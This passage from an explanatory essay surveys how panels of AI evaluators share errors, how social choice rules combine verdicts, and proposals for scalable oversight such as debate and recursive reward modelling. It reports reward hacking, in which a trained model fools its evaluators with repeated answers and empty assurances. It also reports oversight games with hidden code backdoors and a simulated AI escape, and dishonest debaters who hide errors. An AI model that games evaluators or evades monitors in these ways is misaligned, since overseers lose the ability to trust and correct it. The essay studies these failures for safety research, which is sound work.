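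Chen did this for 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Its predictions were exact for two models and became less accurate as Chen added more, so it is least reliable for large panels, which developers might hope are the safest.

Multiple-choice tests can hide failures that all the models share, because with many models and only a few options, at least one will often guess right. On 79 difficult multiple-choice science questions, at least one model always found the right answer. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, every model failed on 10 of them.

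The failures are few, and an error in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model. Five AI judges marked the written science answers, and they may have shared errors of their own. Chen's models were also answering questions, not judging other systems' answers. The mathematical point applies to both tasks, but the 5.2% is not the failure rate of a panel of judges.

### Training against four evaluators

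In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a Qwen model with four billion parameters to solve school mathematics problems, using a panel of evaluators, and then continued the training. After each attempt, an evaluator read the problem and the solution and answered the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gave to "Yes". The reward did not depend on the known correct answers, but the researchers used them to track the model's real accuracy.

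The system first served as its own evaluator. Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost matching a system trained with the correct answers. This result supports the idea that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. But when training continued much longer, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The system repeated its final answer many times and added empty assurances that the answer had to be correct, which made the evaluator more likely to accept wrong solutions.

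Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four models from different makers: the Qwen system itself, a Llama model from Meta, SmolLM3 from Hugging Face and a Mistral model. The last three stayed fixed during training. The reward rose more smoothly than before, but accuracy again collapsed late in training. The system had found patterns of argument that led most of the evaluators to approve wrong solutions.

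This result is more striking because the reward averages the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities, so one very low probability reduces it a great deal. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the ordinary average is about 75%, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to using a single probability of 31%. The system could get very high rewards only if all four evaluators gave "Yes" a high probability.

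One of the four was the system being trained, so the panel had only three outside members. All the models were fairly small, and larger judges might have resisted empty assurances better. The experiment also doesn't show how much the panel delayed the collapse. Still, it contradicts the claim that evaluators from different companies are enough to stop reward hacking, even in arithmetic, where people can easily spot wrong answers.

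### Where shared errors come from

One likely source of shared errors is pretraining, the stage when models learn from text before anyone trains them to judge. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same public writing, so they can pick up the same misconceptions. Eisenstein and colleagues showed that changing the pretraining seed makes reward models less alike. But all their pretraining runs used the same web text, so their experiment doesn't show how much more it would help to vary the text as well.

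Evaluators can also share errors that come from human labels. If the hospital trains five evaluators on the same doctors' judgements, all five can learn to accept a summary without a follow-up date. Using different random seeds won't correct this, and neither will using different companies' models if the hospital fine-tunes them all on those judgements.

Evaluators also tend to favor the same styles. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on 1,203 pairs of answers, each with one sound answer and one flawed one. For the legal and regulatory questions, lawyers helped prepare the sound answers, and an AI model added a flaw while keeping the length and structure the same. In one group of pairs, the flawed answer left out appropriate caveats, as the hospital's reassuring summary does. No reward model preferred the sound answer in more than 77% of those pairs, and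 two preferred it in only 21% and 40%.

But the reward models had different weaknesses. In one test that compared sound answers with answers relying on fake or unsupported authority, the share of cases in which a model preferred the sound answer ranged from 34% to 98%, depending on the model. A panel could correct some of these errors, because a few members would catch what others missed.

Models can also inherit errors from one another. In the experiment by Coste and colleagues, the system and its evaluators all first learned from example answers written by an OpenAI model. When developers train a model on another company's outputs, the two models can share habits despite their different names. Outsiders often can't check this, because companies seldom publish everything they train on.

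Nobody knows how much each source contributes to the correlation between evaluators' errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested whether training on preferences explains why leading models' errors are more strongly correlated. Training small judges on preferences made their errors slightly less correlated, so this training alone seems unlikely to explain the difference.

Some shared errors may also be mistakes in the labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares chatbots with a different kind of judge. On the 92 medical verdicts that this judge got wrong, three chatbots gave the same wrong verdict 56% of the time, about twice as often as independent errors would predict. A shared blind spot could explain this, but so could wrong labels, because every judge that answered correctly would be marked wrong.

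### More members or different kinds of evidence?

Adding more judges of the same kind to a panel soon stops helping. In Kohli's panel, the first five judges provided 90% of the independence that all nine did, and removing any one of six judges improved the panel's accuracy. Weak judges can also outvote strong ones. When Chen combined every trio from a group of 15 models on harder questions, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member.

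Different models do help when they are about equally good. In another of Chen's tests, a vote among different models of similar accuracy beat a vote among repeated answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Mixing strong and weak models can make a panel more independent, but not always more accurate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, adding five small open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On general answers, the enlarged panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On the safety test, the enlarged panel did better, scoring 71.3% against 68.0%.

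Fixed tests and rules differ from AI judges more fundamentally than AI judges differ from each other. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) found that AI judges often missed the same harmful actions, but that there was almost no correlation between the actions they missed and those that rule-based checks missed. Independence doesn't make a rule accurate, but even a narrow rule can catch something that a panel of models misses. For example, the hospital's program for checking scan dates would flag a missing date even if the summary's tone had led every AI judge to rate it highly.

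Human judges seem more independent of one another than AI judges. Kohli estimates that ten people count as 4 to 6 independent judges on the sentence tests, compared with about 2.2 to 2.5 for nine models. But the people's own majority view defined the right answer, so any mistake most of them shared counted as correct, which may make them look more independent than they are. Kohli leaves open whether a panel of people and models would do better. People who judge the same text may also share the models' bias toward confident writing, as Wen and colleagues' raters did.

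The mathematics experiment gives the most direct evidence for using a known outcome. When Rentschler and Roberts returned to a single evaluator and gave it the correct answers to 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable during long training. With answers to only 1%, accuracy declined slightly but did not collapse. A few correct answers therefore helped more than three extra evaluators. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these answers anchor the evaluator's judgment of correctness, though they didn't test this explanation.

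If the same proportion worked for the hospital, it would need to test patients' understanding of about one training summary in a hundred. That might be affordable, but the mathematics problems had exact answers, while quizzes measure patients' understanding imperfectly. None of these experiments trained a system for long against a panel that combined AI judges with rules, people and measured outcomes, so the case for such a panel rests on separate tests of its parts.

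## Who chooses the panel, and how are its verdicts combined?

If a panel mixed AI judges with rules, people and measured outcomes, the hospital would still have to decide what to include, how much weight to give each member, and how to combine their verdicts into one score. These decisions are part of the evaluator's specification, just as the doctors' labels were.

### Three rules, three winners

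Suppose the panel has three evaluators, trained on the judgements of doctors, nurses and patients respectively. Each evaluator gives a score out of 10 to each of three summaries of the nodule report. The detailed summary explains the risk of cancer at length, the gentle one puts reassurance first, and the brief one gives little more than the finding and the date of the next scan.

| | Detailed | Gentle | Brief |
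|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' evaluator | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Nurses' evaluator | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Patients' evaluator | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Mean score | 5.7 | **7** | 6 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 4 | **6** |
| Majority votes won against the other two | **2** | 1 | 0 |

The gentle summary has the highest mean, the brief one has the highest minimum, and the detailed one beats each of the others by two votes to one. The scores are the same under each rule, so the hospital's choice of rule decides which summary the patient reads. Each rule has an advantage. The mean takes account of the strength of each evaluator's preferences. The minimum protects the least satisfied evaluator. A majority vote between two summaries ignores that strength, so no evaluator can gain influence by giving extreme scores.

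The choice of evaluators matters as much as the rule for combining their verdicts. If the hospital added two more evaluators trained on patients' judgements, the gentle summary would beat the detailed one by three votes to two, even if the new evaluators were near-copies of the existing one. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar danger in online votes, where one person may vote from several accounts. The paper draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions.

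Conitzer and colleagues also ask whose judgements an evaluator should learn from. They suggest drawing a representative sample of the people affected, as some citizens' assemblies do, or letting those people elect or appoint representatives. Developers have mostly recruited raters through commercial services such as Mechanical Turk instead. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a reward model trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors reflects an implicit rule for combining their views, not society's preferences.

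### Mistakes and differences in values

Whether averaging makes sense depends on why the evaluators disagree. If three radiologists measure the nodule at 8, 9 and 10 millimetres, it has one true size, and the average is likely to be closer to it than a typical single measurement. But suppose the doctors score the detailed summary 8 because they think patients should know every risk, while the patients score it 2 because they would rather not know. There may be no true score, in which case the average of 5 is a compromise and giving both groups equal weight is a value judgement.

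*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard reward learning assumes raters are interchangeable and that their conflicting answers are noisy readings of a shared standard. The data often can't show whether this is true. If raters split evenly between two summaries, they may all be indifferent, or they may form two camps with strong, opposite preferences.

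Asking each rater more than one question can help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about how people choose, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the mix of preferences in a population. An indifferent rater will often contradict herself, unlike one with a strong preference. But consistency doesn't prove that a disagreement is about values, because a doctor who always overlooks the same omission is also consistent.

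Even if the hospital knew exactly how much each person valued each answer, it would still have to choose a rule for combining those values. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer is worth 2 to everybody, while another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but the first answer scores higher if the rule multiplies one person's value from each half (4 to 3) or takes the minimum (2 to 1).

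The same formula can therefore serve different purposes. In the experiment by Coste and colleagues, taking the lowest score protected against answers that some reward models overrated, and the researchers could test whether it worked. If the evaluators stand for groups with different values, taking the lowest score protects the group that likes an answer least. Whether that group deserves this protection is a moral question that a test of accuracy can't answer.

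### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Majority voting can fail to produce a winner at all. Suppose the three evaluators rank the summaries like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' evaluator | Detailed | Gentle | Brief |
| Nurses' evaluator | Gentle | Brief | Detailed |
| Patients' evaluator | Brief | Detailed | Gentle |

Each ranking is consistent, but the detailed summary beats the gentle one by two votes to one, the gentle one beats the brief one, and the brief one beats the detailed one. This is called a majority cycle. If engineers compare two summaries and then compare the winner with the third, the third will always win.

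Other voting rules break such cycles in different ways. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known rules each produce a different winner.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this difficulty has no complete solution. For three or more options, Arrow looked for a rule that would turn individual rankings into a group ranking and meet four conditions:

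- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group ranking is complete and contains no cycles.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

The only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which one member's preferences always become the group's. Majority voting fails the second condition. Most practical rules violate the fourth, called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

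The Borda count, one of these, gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it. Suppose six of ten raters prefer a candid summary to a reassuring one. Somebody then adds a clumsy paraphrase of the reassuring summary, which every rater places just below the original. The candid summary now gets 12 points, the reassuring one 14 and the paraphrase 4. The reassuring summary wins, although no rater has changed their mind about which of the original two is better.

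This affects chatbots because standard reward learning resembles a Borda count. Halpern and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by how often they beat a randomly drawn rival, if it has unlimited comparisons and can score each answer separately. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the number of paraphrases in the data can change which answer gets the highest reward. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that have many near-duplicates, but someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-duplicates.

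### Do scores avoid the theorem?

Arrow's theorem is about rankings, whereas most evaluators give scores. Averaging scores always produces a complete ranking without cycles. It ranks one option above another whenever every member does, and it has no dictator as long as no single member has all the weight. Only the fourth condition fails, because the result depends on the size of the score differences as well as on which option each member scores higher. If the patients' evaluator in the first table had given the gentle summary 5 instead of 10, it would still have scored that summary above the detailed one, but the detailed one would have had the higher mean.

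A looser version of the condition still holds, because comparing two summaries by their mean scores requires only the scores of those two. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, cited in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), also supports adding scores up. If a group makes consistent choices under uncertainty, and is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then its preferences must be a weighted sum of theirs. But the theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be.

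Averaging also assumes that a point from one evaluator means the same as a point from another. The economist Amartya Sen showed that if nobody can compare their scales, Arrow's impossibility theorem still applies even though the evaluators give scores. The hospital could try to solve this by rescaling each evaluator's scores so that its lowest-scored summary gets 0 and its highest-scored gets 1. In the first table, the detailed summary would then win, with a mean of 0.67 against 0.50 for the gentle one.

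Suppose a badly wrong summary is now added, which the doctors' and nurses' evaluators score at 0 and the patients' evaluator scores at 5. The new summary cannot win, but it changes the scales. The gentle summary's mean rises to 0.82, the detailed one's stays at 0.67, and the gentle one wins. Stretching the scores has made the result depend on irrelevant options again.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites Arrow's theorem as proof that nobody can combine diverse preferences into one reward without making value choices. The theorem alone doesn't prove this for preferences expressed as scores, but the conclusion still seems right, because somebody has to choose how to scale and weight the scores.

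### How far standard training can fall short

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares the formula that developers minimise in training to a hidden ballot, because the formula combines people's conflicting judgements by a rule that nobody chose openly. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much worse the outcome can be as a result.

They assume that each person gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, where an answer's score is its value multiplied by a constant β. Choices follow values more reliably when β is larger. At β = 5, a person picks the better answer 73% of the time if the values differ by 0.2, and more than 99% of the time if they differ by 1.

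Suppose 70 of 100 patients value a reassuring summary at 0.6 and a candid one at 0.4, while the other 30 value them at 0 and 1. At β = 5, the reassuring summary wins about 51% of comparisons, so a reward model will score it higher. But its average value is only 0.42, compared with 0.58 for the candid one. The comparisons capture little of the strength of the minority's preference, because a patient who cares five times as much still gets one vote. Gölz and colleagues say the reward model describes a "mythical" user, whose preferences may match nobody's.

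They measure the loss by dividing the best achievable average value by the average value that the trained system delivers. They call this ratio distortion, and here it is about 1.4. If each person makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

for every possible population. At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so even the best method can promise only about 40% of the achievable value.

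For large β, the worst-case distortion of standard reinforcement learning from human feedback is at least about twice this limit. When developers also restrict how far the system may drift from its starting model, the worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with β, or have no upper limit if the two answers in each comparison are not drawn independently. These are worst cases, so they don't show how much a typical chatbot loses.

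A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the theoretical limit with or without the restriction on drift. It drops the single reward and looks for a mixture of answers that people would, on average, like at least as much as any other mixture. In the majority cycle above, it would send each summary a third of the time. This treats the three evaluators equally, but patients may not want the way they learn about a possible cancer to be chosen at random.

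Averages can also hide a badly served group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove that a system can match the same limit for every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. This requires telling the system which groups each user belongs to and letting it give different users different answers. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning, so it got about 93% of the value of its own best fixed choice instead of 78%. But someone has to write the list in advance, and any group left off it gets no guarantee of its own.

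Personal answers suit the hospital because each summary goes to one patient, but they help less with decisions that affect several people, such as who should receive a donated kidney. These results also take people's preferences as the target. For the hospital, a distortion of 1 would mean that patients got the summaries they liked best, which might well be the reassuring ones.

### Making the rule explicit

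Conitzer and colleagues propose adding a visible voting step to training. A jury would rank several answers to the same question, a stated rule would merge the rankings, and the reward model would learn from the merged ranking. Alternatively, a model could learn to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, and developers would combine its predictions for a representative sample of the population. That would give more people a say, but only if the predictions were accurate, and checking them would require another evaluator.

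Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary training already gives weights to raters. In their simplified model, where every preference is a weighted sum of an answer's features, a trained system has the same average effect as picking a rater at random for each question and following that rater's choice. If doctors supply 80% of the hospital's labels for every kind of question, they in effect decide 80% of the cases.

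Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximising average value subject to a floor, below which no person's or group's benefit may fall. They tested this using the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Both standard training and a rule that maximised only the average left some of these people worse off than if the system had picked answers at random. Adding a floor prevented this but lowered the average. They acknowledge that weights and floors "concentrate power in whoever sets them", and leave open who that should be.

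### A parliament of moral views

The members of a panel can also represent moral theories. Some philosophers argue that natural selection shaped human values without regard to moral truth, so people have no good reason to trust those values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, worry that a capable AI might accept such an argument, rightly or wrongly, and drop a protective value that people gave it.

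Dale and Saad would therefore give power to a parliament of AIs with very different outlooks, and let it act only when a large share of its members agree. They expect that an argument that persuades one member will usually fail to persuade another, so the parliament will do nothing. If inaction is a mistake, people can correct it later, while a catastrophic action may be irreversible.

Dale and Saad's illustration is a proposed test using three copies of GPT-4, for which they report no results. One copy would be trained to reason as a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, another as a believer in moral duties, and the third as a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers would give all three made-up evidence that evolution explains why people think early death is bad. The three would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger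 budget, without knowing that the person is imaginary. One vote against would stop the killing.

The proposal doesn't require anyone to decide which moral theory is true, and giving every member a veto is a strong safeguard when doing nothing is safe. Dale and Saad concede that the proposal loses much of its appeal in cases such as motorway driving, where inaction can kill. It also depends on the members making different mistakes, and three copies of one model may share mistakes despite being assigned different philosophies.

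The obvious objection is that somebody has to allot the seats. Under majority rule, the outcome could depend on whether two versions of utilitarianism count as one view or two, just as the Borda count depended on a paraphrase. If every member has a veto, a duplicate adds no power, but a new view can block decisions that all the others accept. A single member who objected to every medical summary would stop the hospital from sending any.

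Dale and Saad leave open the panel's size, membership and required level of agreement, and would adjust them after testing. This works for their example because everyone already knows the right answer. It helps much less with disputed questions, such as how much to tell a frightened patient, because the designers would have to decide which verdict counted as a success.

### A smaller choice

Choosing a rule is still easier than writing down everything people value. The hospital could publish its rule in one sentence: "We send the summary whose lowest score is highest." Patients could work out whom this favours, try it on examples like those above, and object. They couldn't do that with the billions of numbers inside a reward model. Social choice theory also lists known faults the hospital could check for, such as sensitivity to paraphrases. Wojtowicz and colleagues likewise say the advantage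 of stating the weights openly is that people can then challenge them.

But the hospital can't settle this choice with another vote without choosing how to count that vote. Halpern and colleagues make the same point about the written principles, or constitutions, that some developers use to guide AI judges, since somebody has to combine people's views about what the principles should be. A fair rule also can't correct an error that all the evaluators share.

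## Can the regress be made harmless?

The hospital could keep asking who checks each evaluator without ever reaching one that needs no checking. Some researchers accept this and try to make the regress harmless. One strategy is to make judging easier than the work being judged at every level, so that people with help can still judge systems that outperform them. Another is to have a single system learn at every level at once, so that every level can be corrected.

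### Recursive reward modelling

A doctor can compare a short summary with its report in a few minutes, but would struggle to judge a 300-page treatment guideline written by an AI system. For work like this, Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling, which trains AI helpers for the judge:

1. People train a system with an ordinary reward model, on a task they can judge unaided.
2. That system helps them judge the work of another system, which has a harder task.
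3. The newer system then helps them judge a third, and so on.

A helper's task differs from that of the system it helps to judge. In one of their examples, a system runs experiments and writes research papers, while a helper reviews whether the experiments were done correctly and reported accurately. For the hospital's guideline, one helper could check that each cited trial found what the guideline claims. That task is much narrower than writing the guideline, and a doctor can check the helper by reading a single trial.

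People do a smaller share of the judging with each round and leave more of the details to helpers they have come to trust. The judging also has to be divided without gaps. If no helper considers side effects, training could push the guideline's treatment of them in any direction. Leike and colleagues would have one system propose a division and another look for omissions, or would use real-world outcomes as feedback on the division. Someone would still have to train the second system or choose the outcomes.

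Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors grow or shrink from round to round. Suppose each round adds one wrong judgement per thousand. If each round also halves the errors it inherits, the total never reaches two per thousand. If each round instead enlarges the inherited errors by half, the total passes 100 per thousand in the tenth round. Leike and colleagues suggest using panels and also training systems to look for mistakes, but a panel would do little about errors its members share.

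### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose having two systems expose each other's mistakes to a human judge. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. Only one can win, so each has a reason to point out the other's errors.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a judge deciding where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge had thought of neither point but can assess both. A debate follows a single line of argument, and a debater who abandons that line loses. If both sides argue as well as possible, the result is evidence about all the arguments they could have made.

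The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, but they give an example in which it is clearly true. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. She must say how many are in each half of the range, and if her two figures add up to 170, at least one of them is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, names a wrong half, Alice splits it again, and after about ten splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add Alice's figures and test whether one number is prime. A dispute about the primes below a trillion would take about 40 splits.

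Their theorem generalises this example to judges that work in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps they take grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge, answering alone, can solve the problems in a class called P. If someone else proposes an answer and the judge only checks it, the class is NP, which includes the round-trip problem. With a debate of polynomially many turns, the class is PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially long.

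The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge is a program that never misapplies its rule. More importantly for the regress, it proves that a suitable judge exists for each problem, not that any particular person is one. Irving and colleagues describe these results as "analogies only".

Irving and colleagues also tried debate on images of handwritten digits. Two programs argued over which digit an image showed, revealing pixels to a third program that acted as judge. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59% to 89% when six pixels were revealed. The revealed pixels were always genuine, and Irving and colleagues warn that debate fails without evidence of this kind. For example, debating a coin toss is useless if nobody reveals the coin. Similarly, a doctor can't know what a patient at home has understood unless somebody asks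 the patient.

### Errors that nobody can find

A dishonest debater can also win by hiding an error where the opponent can't find it, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. She splits its possible divisors into a thousand ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a divisor. Bob runs a quick test which shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its divisors. He knows that at least one of Alice's claims about the ranges is false, but to say which one, he would have to find a divisor, and that could be beyond any computer.

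Jan Leike, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, replies that people can learn how the quick test works and accept its result as evidence. It is harder when a system has a reliable intuition that it can't explain. Leike would then discard the work for lack of evidence, whether or not the intuition was right. This policy is safe, but it wastes some of the system's ability.

The original debate theorem assumed that an honest debater could simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate in which an honest debater can win with polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, which gives up the advantage of examining only one disputed step.

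*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debates but no longer requires Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

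In the prime example, Bob could give each of Alice's thousand claims a probability of 99.9%. These probabilities imply one false claim on average, which is enough to defeat her conclusion. To win, Alice would have to show that one of his probabilities is clearly wrong, and she can't find the divisor either.

Under this rule, Alice could lose even if the number really were prime, because Bob could give the same probabilities and each would be wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. Alice could offer several runs of the quick test instead, since a slight doubt about each run would hardly affect the conclusion. They compare a stable argument to good test coverage in software, where no single test has to settle whether the code works.

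"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that an honest prover with a stable argument can always win. It also proves that, even when the argument is unstable, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power than the prover. So a true claim may be rejected when it has no stable argument, but a false one doesn't gain from obfuscation. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the paper's authors found and fixed the mistake.

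This result is a substantial answer to the obfuscated arguments problem, but only for idealised debaters. It also assumes that human judgement on the smallest questions is correct. If every doctor believes that calm patients are informed, an honest debater can't win by saying otherwise.

### Chains of overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often weaker systems would succeed in overseeing stronger ones. They had language models play games between a Guard, which tries to maintain oversight, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. There were four games:

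- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them.
- In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters who argue for opposite answers.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a harmful function in a program and another inspects the program.
- In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

Engels and colleagues rated the players using Elo, a rating system from chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to win one game in eleven. Each model had a general score, taken from a public ranking of chatbots, and separate scores as Guard and as Houdini in each game. They then measured how a model's skill in each role rose with its general score.

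The effect of general capability differed considerably between the games. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, capability helped the attacker more than the inspector, because more capable attackers more often wrote backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

Engels and colleagues model a chain of Guards by assuming that a Guard that wins against a slightly stronger model can trust it, and that this model then guards against an even stronger one. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so its probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities. Adding steps makes each contest easier for the Guard but adds more chances to fail.

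Their formula gives the following results when the final system is 400 general points above the first Guard, and a point of general ability adds a point of skill in either role:

| Steps in the chain | Guard has a 400-point advantage at equal ability | Guard and Houdini are evenly matched at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 56% | 3% |
| 4 | 52% | 2% |

A second step helps a little if the game favours the Guard, but every extra step makes failure more likely if the players are evenly matched. A chain of overseers can therefore only use an advantage the overseer already has.

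Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight across a 400-point gap would succeed 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames, given the skills they measured and the best number of steps for each game. The figure for Debate is 51.7%, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Success generally fell as the gap widened. For comparison, they cite an American standard for nuclear reactors that requires less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation.

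These percentages don't predict how well real oversight would perform. The models were instructed to act deceptively, and the games were much simpler than real work. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but a mistake at one step could make later mistakes more or less likely. The method is more useful than the percentages because it could show whether a proposed form of oversight favours the overseer before anyone relies on a chain of it.

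### Is judging really easier?

Recursive reward modelling and debate both assume that judging is easier than doing. Leike supports this assumption with examples from many kinds of work. Buyers can compare smartphones that they couldn't build, and employers can assess staff in much less time than the job takes. Leike also reports that when a language model pointed out possible flaws in a piece of work, people found 50% more flaws than they did unaided.

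Scientific papers are a harder test. Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to produce and about 12 hours to review. Separate committees that reviewed the same papers still agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time.

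Leike also gives exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether someone else's is genuine. Food supplements are hard for buyers to test, and the market is often full of poor ones. Work designed to deceive is harder to judge than honest work. For example, a system could plant a hidden weakness in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this method would miss it. If reviewers can't safely run a program, rewriting it may be easier than finding what is wrong with it.

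Leike's plan doesn't require every kind of work to be easier to judge than to do, because it only involves supervising AI systems that do alignment research. If alignment research were no easier to judge than to do, human researchers would have the same problem, because recognising a colleague's solution would be at least as hard as finding one.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes doubts that AI systems can supervise stronger ones in this way. Like Byrnes's earlier objections, these doubts concern future AI that learns continuously by trial and error, not chatbots. Byrnes knows of no way to make even a weak version of this future AI trustworthy, so the chain would have no trustworthy system to start from. A trustworthy supervisor would also have to learn a stronger system's ideas and options to follow what it was doing, and learning them might change the supervisor's own motives.

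Byrnes's remaining objection is that spot checks would stop working. Suppose an AI has spent six months planning a new company. Each decision depends on everything it has learned about the market, the staff and the earlier plans. A supervisor who looks at one decision in a thousand can't judge it without learning most of this too, so checking a few decisions takes nearly as much work as checking all of them.

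The strength of this objection depends on whether the work comes in separate pieces. The hospital's summaries do, and a doctor can judge any one of them against the original report. A system that had managed a patient's treatment for a year, changing its methods as it went, would be much harder to check. Leike's examples mostly involve finished products, such as phones and papers, so they are weaker evidence about ongoing work like this.

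### Learning at every level

In *Learning Normativity*, Demski proposes giving up the search for a level that people can get exactly right. The system should instead learn at every level: what people want, how to learn it, how to judge ways of learning it, and so on.

The system shouldn't fully trust any feedback. People might decide how much weight a comment gets but not what the system must conclude from it, so that later evidence can outweigh it. The system should also be able to reinterpret old feedback. When a doctor calls a summary "weird", she may mean unusual or bad, and the system might not work out which she meant until months later.

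No part of the system should be exempt from correction, including the part that handles corrections. What the system learns at one level must also apply at others, because people could never teach infinitely many levels separately. For example, a preference for simple explanations helps in interpreting a doctor's labels and in choosing among methods of interpreting them.

Demski also wants the system to generalise from corrections, becoming more suspicious of hypotheses that resemble one people rejected. Ordinary probability theory doesn't do this by itself. Suppose a system considers four hypotheses about its task equally likely, and two of them are harmful in almost the same way. If people notice only one of the two and rule it out, the other three each rise from 25% to 33%, including the harmful one that people missed.

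### Quantilizers

Demski builds a first attempt from quantilizers, which are systems that deliberately avoid searching for the highest score. A quantilizer needs three things:

- a value function, which scores the options
- a safe distribution, which is a way of drawing options at random that seldom produces a catastrophic one
- a fraction q, which sets how selective the system is

It ranks the options from the safe distribution by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

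Suppose one option in a million is catastrophic and q is 1%. Of every million options, 10,000 are in the top 1%. At worst, the value function ranks the catastrophic option among them, and the quantilizer then picks it with a probability of one in 10,000. In general, if a fraction p of the options is catastrophic, the risk is at most p/q. This bound holds however bad the value function is, whereas a system that always took the top-scoring option could choose the catastrophic one every time.

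Best-of-K gives a similar guarantee. The winner can be catastrophic only if at least one of the K drafts is, so with 100 drafts the risk is again at most one in 10,000.

The guarantee applies to a single choice. If the hospital used this quantilizer for 10,000 summaries, it could expect up to one catastrophe. The limit also does not protect against common errors. Suppose the safe distribution consists of summaries like those doctors write, and 2% of them leave out the second scan. With q at 1%, p/q is greater than 1, so every summary in the top 1% could leave it out. If the value function measures patient satisfaction, many of them probably would.

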